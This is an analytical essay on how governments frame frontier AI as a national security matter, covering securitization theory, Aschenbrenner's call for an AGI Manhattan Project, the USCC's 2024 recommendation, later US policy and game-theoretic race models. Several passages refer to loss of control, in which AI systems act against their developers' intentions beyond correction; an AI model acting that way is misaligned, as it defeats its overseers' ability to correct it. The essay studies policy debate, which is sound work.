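# Treating frontier AI as a national security matter, and what that does to the case for halting it

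## How a technology becomes a national security matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Since about 2024, governments and AI companies have increasingly described it as decisive for military and economic power. Where that description is accepted, security institutions gain a say over the technology. These include defense ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies, export-control offices and the committees that oversee them.

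Governments have also worried publicly that AI could be catastrophic. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met leaders of the AI industry to discuss existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent ruin, as Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry record in *Existential security* (2023). Ministers might hear from their own advisers that the next models may bring loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct, and still refuse to slow development. They need not be confused or insincere. If they believe that a rival state will build the same models within months, and that whoever builds them first can dictate terms, they can hold that AI is dangerous and that delay is more dangerous. There is a literature on how officials come to think about software in this way, though most of it is about subjects other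 than AI.

"Slowing" AI covers several policies. A halt stops the development of more capable frontier models, temporarily or indefinitely. Pacing lets development continue but deliberately keeps it below the maximum possible speed. Both require a development limit, which is a rule on what developers may train or how fast, such as a ceiling on compute (the processing power, mainly from specialized chips, used to train and run models). An access control instead governs who may obtain or use a model, and leaves the developer free to build a stronger one. For example, a company barred from selling its best model abroad can start training the successor immediately, so a severe restriction does not by itself show that a government has slowed AI. Security officials often have good reason to like access controls, which keep a capability from rivals, and to dislike development limits, which also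 keep it from their own side.

### Securitization and its reverse

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The standard account comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at a peace research institute in that city, and its main text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They wanted to know how only some harms come to count as matters of survival, since the size of the harm does not decide it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the politics of AI, gives the example of a coal plant that country A builds near its border, whose smoke kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant, but if A fired a missile that killed five people, few would be surprised to see B bomb the launch site.

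Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that "security" is a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. In his words, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". By calling a development a security problem, a state's representative claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

The 1998 book made this into a sequence, which Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* lays out step by step. A securitizing actor (a minister, an agency, a lobby) presents something as a threat to a referent object, which is whatever the actor says must survive, most often the state. The actor asks an audience to accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy or spending without the usual scrutiny. This is a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization only if the audience accepts. For example, an intelligence chief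 might tell a legislative committee that a rival's progress in AI puts the nation's survival in doubt, and that the leading companies should therefore be exempt from a safety law. If the committee does not accept this, AI remains an ordinary matter of regulation and commerce.

The theory is weakest on the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016) that the 1998 book offers no usable test of acceptance. The case for the threat must "gain enough resonance", but nobody can say how much is enough. There may also be several audiences. The paper cites a study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but got the agreement he needed from Parliament. The public might likewise remain unconvinced that AI is a national security matter even after the few legislators and officials who control budgets and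 export licenses have accepted that it is.

Wæver also argued that some dangers fit the security mold better than others. Security has historically been the field in which states threaten one another and try to impose their wills. Its logic comes from war, where each side faces a test it must not lose and so commits everything it has. Pollution fits this logic badly because nobody intends it. In the case of AI, a rival state fits well because it acts intentionally, while loss of control looks, at least at first, like a laboratory accident and so is closer to pollution. If Wæver is right, we would expect security institutions to take up the danger from a rival far more readily than the danger of an accident, even where the evidence for each is equally good.

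One objection is that the theory overstates the importance of language. Realists in international relations hold that some things are threatening whatever anyone calls them. An army would surely be interested in software that could break into an enemy's networks, even if no official had used the word "security". Critics more sympathetic to the theory say it puts too much weight on a single dramatic speech, when issues often become security matters quietly, through fences, linked databases and new specialist offices, as Baele and Thomson report. Wæver conceded in part, accepting that the word achieves little unless the speaker also has the means to block the threat.

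Still, the material facts about AI don't seem to settle how governments frame it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. In the government texts they found both a grammar of threat, with an adversary, urgency and exceptional measures, and a grammar of risk, with diffuse future harms that call for monitoring and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI leaned heavily toward risk, while a 2024 State Department statement used neither grammar. These offices belonged to one government and wrote about the same technology at nearly the same time, and the study links the difference to their mandates and structure. The sample is small and hand-selected, and the coding covers wording rather than the policies that followed, but the findings are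 enough to cast doubt on the idea that the technology alone determines how it is described.

Desecuritization, the reverse process, returns an issue from emergency or security handling to ordinary politics, law or commerce. Wæver generally preferred it ("less security, more politics!"), and his model case was détente in Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated nearly all contact between their societies and the West as a danger to their survival, which gave them a pretext for repression. The West German leader Willy Brandt set out to remove that pretext by stabilizing the status quo first. Once the regimes had less to fear, Western diplomats could press human rights and exchange as matters for negotiation. Wæver thought this softening helped make the collapse of 1989 possible, though he did not call it the cause. The process was slow and depended on reassuring the people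 who had the power to declare an emergency.

An advocate of halting AI, however, may not want the issue left to ordinary politics, which weighs safety against growth and convenience and hardly ever stops a whole line of research. An international halt would be an extraordinary measure. *Against Aschenbrenner* observes that most technologies produce neither a global pause nor a crash program (such as the "Manhattan Project" for AI proposed in Washington in 2024), because people weigh their costs and benefits in the usual way instead of treating them as questions of survival. Some theorists therefore defend securitization in a genuine emergency. Baele and Thomson cite Floyd's "just securitization theory", which sets out criteria for when securitization would be morally right.

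### Humanity as the thing under threat

If a halt requires an emergency, that emergency could in principle be a threat to everyone. Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a state, such as humanity as a whole. It is unlikely to succeed because, as Buzan and Wæver argued in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (2009), states and similar groups readily cast one another as threats, whereas appeals on behalf of the whole system have trouble finding an audience. Word counts from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, give a rough idea of the contrast. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, by the count in *Against Aschenbrenner*. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one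 unambiguously refers to the danger that AI poses to humankind.

The fullest study of what happens when the national and humanity-wide framings meet is a dissertation by Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto. Sears defended it in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and died the following March; later writers usually cite it as a 2023 work. He wanted to explain why states so seldom take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. Sears counts a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to reduce or neutralize the danger.

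*Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases from the study. Four count as successes or partial successes: nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would cool the planet). The other six are international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. According to the abstract on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears gave three of the ten a full historical treatment: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward.

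Sears found that the outcome depended on the great powers, since no world authority can speak or act for humanity. Extraordinary action became possible when they agreed that humanity was in danger, but not when each saw the others as the main danger. The clearest example is the atomic bomb, which the powers feared less than losing an arms race. Sears named three conditions that influence whether states frame a threat as one to humanity or to the nation: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the strength of the domestic groups pressing the state to adopt either framing, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions favor the national framing and, in the words of the abstract, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

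It is unclear how far to trust this pattern, because the coding of the cases is open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, doubted in his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) that the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program ever. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds no success among the many attempts concerning nuclear weapons and climate change. If every disputed case is excluded, only the ozone hole remains, a problem of refrigerants and spray cans in which militaries had little stake. The national framing would then seem to prevail almost every time, but it might not be the cause. States may cooperate where a technology has little military use and compete where it has a great deal, with the framing a result of that difference.

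Sears's condition about the distribution of power leaves some room for this, and ten cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Belfield proposed international control of anti-ballistic missiles as a further case, and it is hard to explain in purely material terms. Missile defenses had a clear military use, but the great powers agreed to limit them anyway.

In *Existential Security* (2020), Sears proposed a framework for security policy centered on human survival. Hobson and Corry doubt that humanity can simply replace the nation as the thing to be protected. Somebody has to define humanity and decide what protecting it requires, and they recall how much violence people have already committed in the name of humanity and civilization. They also argue that a risk is vaguer than a threat. Almost anything might contribute to a risk, so emergency measures against risks have no natural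 stopping point. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet. And because security practices developed within nation-states, with an "us" and a "them", they argue that a global version may amount to the existing powers policing everybody else.

A halt to AI in humanity's name would require inspecting data centers, and the states best equipped to do that are also in the race. A rival's intelligence service can be expected to suspect that the halt serves the interests of whoever proposed it. Vuori observes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that universal appeals often hide their author and lend moral weight to parochial interests. However, treating AI as a threat to humanity need not always conflict with treating it as a national security matter. Belfield drew from Sears's work the lesson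 that national survival requires humanity's survival, in which case a defense ministry might favor restraint on national security grounds.

### The disarmament argument

When states do see one another as the danger, even cautious behavior can feed a race. In what theorists call a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Even if neither side wants domination, a government that speeds up its AI program purely for fear of falling behind gives its rival a reason to speed up too, and the rival's response then seems to confirm the fear. Baele and Thomson note that Wæver came to think securitization tends to stimulate security dilemmas, conflict and escalation.

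To a government in that position, slowing AI looks like disarming alone in front of an armed opponent. People who make the argument often leave a step or two unstated. In full, it has five premises:

1. Frontier AI confers a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.
2. A rival state is racing to build it.
3. Slowing down, whether by a halt or by pacing, forfeits the lead to that rival.
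4. Losing the race is worse than the danger of running it, loss of control included.
5. No enforceable agreement is available under which the rivals would slow down together.

The conclusion is that a government should not slow frontier AI. Ministers can draw it while granting that AI is dangerous, because of the fourth premise. The conclusion rules out limits on development but not controls on access. A government that accepts all five premises has good reason to want access controls, since a lead is worth little if the rival can buy or steal the model.

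## The 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The best-known version of the disarmament argument came from outside government. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within about four years the United States would have a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI had fired him that April. By his account, he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Alongside the essay, he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at practically any intellectual task. He therefore stood to gain if others came to share his view.

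### Aschenbrenner's argument

He saw AI abilities rise from roughly a preschooler's to a smart high-school student's between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2023. The compute used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together these made a gain of about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. Turning chatbots into agents that carry out whole tasks would help further. He therefore expected another jump of the same size by 2027, which would plausibly mean AGI. Hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

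In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay's chapter on China, Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead could matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that if superintelligence produced a century of military advances in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thought it might even allow the leader to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces.

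He did not think the United States could count on having that lead. He thought China could build power plants faster, and that security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal either the key algorithms or a model's weights, the learned numbers that amount to a copy of the model.

In *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that fear would take hold in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government AI project would be running by 2027 or 2028. The government need not nationalize the leading laboratories. They might "voluntarily" merge under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, while Congress appropriated trillions of dollars and a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site. He argued that only the state could protect the work from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should have sole command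 of what he considered a weapon. He called his main claim descriptive, although he also wrote that the project was the only sane option.

Aschenbrenner called controlling systems smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem. He thought that developers might have to pause for six months during the most rapid progress, or shift much of their compute to safety research. In his view, a two-year lead over other countries would leave time for this, but a two-month lead would not. He put little faith in treaties, because a signatory that secretly restarted its program could gain a decisive edge within months. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. His argument therefore supports the leading country slowing down at a time it chooses, and going as fast as it can until then.

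### The commissioners' recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, made a similar proposal that November. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

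The commissioners asked for the executive branch to receive money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked for the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings in American defense procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders ahead of all others, so the program would have had priority in buying chips and electrical equipment. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commissioners gave no specific investment strategy. The recommendation contains no provision for safety or loss of control.

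All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Robin Cleveland was the chairman and Reva Price the vice chair. The others included Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton scholar of the rivalry with China; Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official; Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide; and Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir. They voted on the whole report, so we cannot infer from the vote how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

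The idea seems to have come from Kuiken, who told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed it to his colleagues. It is unclear whether he took it from Aschenbrenner's essay, but the essay was circulating in politics by then. Ivanka Trump had recommended it online in September 2024, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, cites her post, the essay and the USCC's report together.

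At a hearing on the report, Kuiken said that if China got to AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", according to The Washington Times (2024). In the interview with Axios, he described the program as a set of contracts with AI companies and pointed out that the Apollo program and the original Manhattan Project had also worked through industry. When the interviewer asked about loss of control, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and added that there were "definitely risks along the way".

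This does not really answer the question. If people lose control of an AI system, it matters much less which government paid for it. Kuiken asserted the fourth premise of the disarmament argument, that losing the race is worse than the danger of running it, without comparing the two. When asked about regulation, Schriver said he thought the administration was not wholly against it, and that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead. The physicist Max Tegmark had drawn the opposite conclusion the day after the report appeared. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called a race to AGI "a suicide race".

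### The evidence that China was racing

Helberg told Martina and Tong that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report contains no evidence of a Chinese AGI program. The full text, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend an American race to build it.

The commissioners did document a large Chinese effort to lead in AI generally, including military uses. But the USCC summary describes China as having "mixed success" in that effort, with the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and models. This is good evidence of rivalry and a reasonable basis for worrying that China might catch up, but it does not show that Chinese leaders had decided to build AGI before anyone else.

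Drafting errors weakened the report's case. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as a closed model. Its definition of AGI is inconsistent, since it covers systems "as good as or better than" humans but also requires them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These errors do not show that the report is wrong about China.

Kuiken also came closest to replying on the evidence. He told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model much closer to the American ones than many people expected. In May he went further, saying he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025).

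This assumption has some merit, since DeepSeek did come as a surprise and a defense planner who waits for proof may wait too long. But officials can't use an assumption they are supposed to hold at all times as evidence, because no discovery about China could count against it. American politicians and defense officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

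### What the government adopted

As of December 2026, the United States has no known Manhattan-style project to build AGI. A month after the USCC made the proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) found in *The Manhattan Trap* that it had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most American policymakers wanted to keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require rushing to build superintelligence. Two years later this is still a fair description of policy, though officials now speak of a race far more freely.

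The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race." It called for lighter regulation, more infrastructure and the spread of American AI abroad, and left private companies to build frontier models. Two orders that President Trump issued the day it was published, listed on the government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, dealt with faster federal permits for data centers and with exports of American chips, models and standards to allies.

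The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the program closest in rhetoric to the 2024 call. American officials likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. But it funds AI-assisted science in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The Department of Energy leads the program, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

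In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and chose 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). By Huxiu's count, universities lead 168 of these, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The Department of Energy announced another $159 million in October (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). For comparison, Aschenbrenner expected that by 2027 or 2028 companies would be training models on single computing clusters costing $100 billion or more.

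In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order renamed the whole field and did not set up a project to build superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense. The official website now says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds, "We intend to win it", which could easily be mistaken for an announcement of such a project. On the day of the order, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

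The USCC then turned to other priorities. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission also called for a sweeping initiative on quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but locates China's strength in open models and in the data that Chinese factories generate by using them. On that account, China could build a lasting advantage even if the United States succeeded in limiting China's training compute. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever first builds one decisive system wins the race.

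According to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026, but most of his political predictions had not come true. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and export controls had loosened. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so he could still be right. A secret project is also conceivable, since the original Manhattan Project was hidden even from the vice president, but Katzke and Futerman think the scale of the work would probably make secrecy impossible.

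### How far the analogy holds

The original project ran on contracts with industry, as Kuiken said, but the US government was the only customer for an atomic bomb and paid for all of it. AI companies have many customers. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes how some of them contribute to the Genesis Mission at their own expense in the hope of later revenue. Aschenbrenner conceded that his version would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. A government can halt a program that it alone funds by cutting off the money, but companies with other customers would carry on. To stop them, the government would need an enforceable limit on development.

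The bomb was also a definite object, and a test in July 1945 showed that it worked, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz (2025) identifies this as one of the main objections to the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The USCC's definition of AGI is so loose that it would be hard to say when the program had succeeded. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could defeat nuclear deterrents. If capabilities grew gradually, rivals could keep up.

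Aschenbrenner's healthy lead also depends on secrecy. The Manhattan Project had far tighter security than any AI company, yet Soviet spies still got into it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarizes, concludes that even wartime security would let the key ideas of AI leak, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety research. If Ord is right, the project might never get the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted it to spend on safety. Aschenbrenner could answer that weak security guarantees something worse. Hardware is another problem because, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*, a project built from existing parts could bring Chinese sabotage devices into its own data centers, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

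Aschenbrenner presents the early history of the bomb as one of slow officials. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner concludes that governments start late and then move very fast. The later history supports his case less well. Many of the scientists had joined for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but the project continued after American investigators in Europe found in late 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near having one. Hatz argues that a nuclear precedent can be a useful warning even where nuclear technology and AI differ, and the project's continuation seems to be such a precedent.

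### Whether the call helps to start the race

Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the essay is not a neutral forecast. If "security" is a speech act, as Wæver held, then telling American officials that China threatens their survival and that a crash program is inevitable makes both hostility and the program more likely. Futerman also finds the reasoning circular because Aschenbrenner cites national security as the reason not to pause, then defends the national security approach by dismissing a pause in a few words.

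To use a healthy lead for safety, officials would have to stop treating AI as a contest for survival just when it looked most decisive. Futerman doubts that they would, and the bomb project supports this doubt, since it continued after Germany had dropped out of the race. Katzke and Futerman's analysis raises another problem. If superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. The belief that it could still win the race might restrain the rival, but a two-year American lead would take that belief away.

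In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. To address this danger, he proposes offering China a deal once it knows it has lost, but he doesn't explain why Chinese leaders would trust the offer.

He would presumably reply to the first charge that the rivalry exists whatever anyone writes. He expected rapid advances and soaring revenues to alert Beijing as well as Washington, and the United States had already restricted chip exports to China in 2022. This is a fair point against the idea that an essay could start the competition, but it establishes only a general rivalry over technology, which Katzke and Futerman insist can exist without a race to superintelligence. Talk of a Manhattan Project may make the two harder to tell apart from abroad. Huxiu's headline calls the Genesis Mission the Manhattan Project of the AI age, although the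 article describes a science program. One commercial website is weak evidence about the Chinese government.

Events have fit neither man's argument well. Futerman suggested that AGI might prove so expensive that only a state that saw it as a national security matter would pay for it, in which case resisting that framing would delay AGI and make a pause easier. Private companies paid instead, and AI advanced about as fast as Aschenbrenner had forecast, but without the government project he had called inevitable. American officials came to share his belief in a race with China but have so far rejected his view of who should run it.

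## Is slowing down unilateral disarmament? The argument premise by premise

Anyone who believes the United States is in a race with China has a reason not to slow down, whoever runs the laboratories, so the disarmament argument doesn't depend on a Manhattan Project for AI. In its best form, the argument requires only that a rival has a fair chance of building superintelligence first and that the rival's dominance would be terrible and perhaps permanent. A proponent can still grant that China may never build superintelligence and that an American program may go wrong. Holding back would also do little for safety if the rival ran the same risks anyway.

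The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash at length, including on deterrence. Two states can build nuclear weapons and deter each other without using them. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a country that held back and then discovered a rival's secret project would have nothing to retaliate with. On this view, restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50%.

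### Two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, gives the clearest model of the choice. Two countries each choose a steady pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets a payoff of *A* while the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from catastrophes such as loss of control. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. A country that stays steady while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*.

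Suppose the rival stays steady. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *x*. That gain is worth (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. To take made-up numbers, let winning be worth 10, losing 2, and *x* one quarter, so that accelerating gains a country 2. If the expected cost of catastrophe is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with country 1's first in each cell:

| *c* = 1 | Country 2 stays steady | Country 2 accelerates |
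|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays steady | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone brings the best result, and each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so they both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. If the expected cost rises to 3 and nothing else changes, the game is different:

| *c* = 3 | Country 2 stays steady | Country 2 accelerates |
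|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays steady | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now mutual restraint brings the best result, and a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence. They use payoffs with wider margins. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

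Even in a stag hunt, a country should race if it expects its rival to race. In the RAND model, this follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to bring about the whole cost *c*, so holding back alone does not reduce the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If two racing countries are more dangerous than one, restraint has some value even when the rival races.

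*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries that can either race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing catastrophe, and one that pauses has none. With two evenly matched countries, a winner who gains everything and little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival races, pausing is the better choice only when losing control is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

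The result changes when one country is well ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time at equal effort, it does better to pause, even against a racing rival, once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower won't join the pause until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader does better to pause even though the follower keeps racing, because the leader would probably win anyway. So slowing down alone can serve a country's own interest, but only if it has a comfortable lead. The 15% is the paper's own reading of expert surveys, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

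Ash's 50% figure is easier to test. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a race in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone wins if it keeps control and meets doom if it doesn't. If doom is *k* times as bad as victory is good, building alone stops being attractive when the chance of doom passes 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing to the rival doesn't affect this threshold, because the comparison is between building alone and neither side building. A commenter on the post objected that leaders might value victory very highly if they expected superintelligence to save them from aging and death.

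Some critics revise the prisoner's dilemma without removing the incentive to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a version in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. It lowers mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, then racing alone to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. It says that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But a country with those payoffs still never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races. The paper's case therefore depends on a country being able to influence whether its rival races, which the payoffs leave out.

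### Would a lead be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman's two conditions for a decisive advantage, a sudden leap in military power and the defeat of nuclear deterrents, are hard to meet. To explain why the leap might not come, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. The racing argument works best if some level lets its owner dominate a rival just one level behind. But a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 and not one at level 29, in which case the winner would need an enormous lead.

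They also point to work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast factories could make them. The political scientist James Fearon believes that states could find ways to protect their nuclear forces that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Fearon's view but warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unfounded.

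The best reply is that a short lead may be enough if AI progress speeds up further progress. Aschenbrenner expected this to happen once AI systems could do AI research. A laboratory that starts a few months ahead could then finish years ahead. Adding compute and data brings diminishing returns, which helps followers catch up, but better algorithms might not have the same limit. Rendall and colleagues think this feedback may already be in its early stages, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

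Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that dominance requires somebody to stay in control of the dominant system, and that control is hardest when capabilities are rising fastest. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about severity, arguing that a system able to overwhelm any army would also overwhelm its owner's. This is a good reason not to be confident of gaining an advantage, but a government that kept control might still have one. Because a decisive lead and a high risk of losing control tend to arrive together, an official can't assume the lead and dismiss the risk. Whether frontier AI will confer a decisive strategic advantage is unknown.

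### Is China racing?

China's government wants to lead in AI. A 2017 state plan set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread AI through industry, public services and consumer products. This fits Abraham and colleagues' suggestion that China may care more about adoption than about the frontier. Neither plan commits the state to building superintelligence first.

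Chinese companies are more explicit about their aims. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue that an American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage.

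Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or actions that suggests a plan to get there before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who writes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little at the frontier, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download them. Much of this evidence is second-hand. All of it is public, and a secret program would leave few traces in speeches, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide the data centers.

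The evidence about technology controls has since become less clear. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The controls would restrict access to AI without limiting its development. A government in a race would want them, but so would one that only wanted to keep valuable technology from a rival. Rendall and colleagues take Washington's repeated loosening of its own chip controls as a sign that it hasn't consistently raced either.

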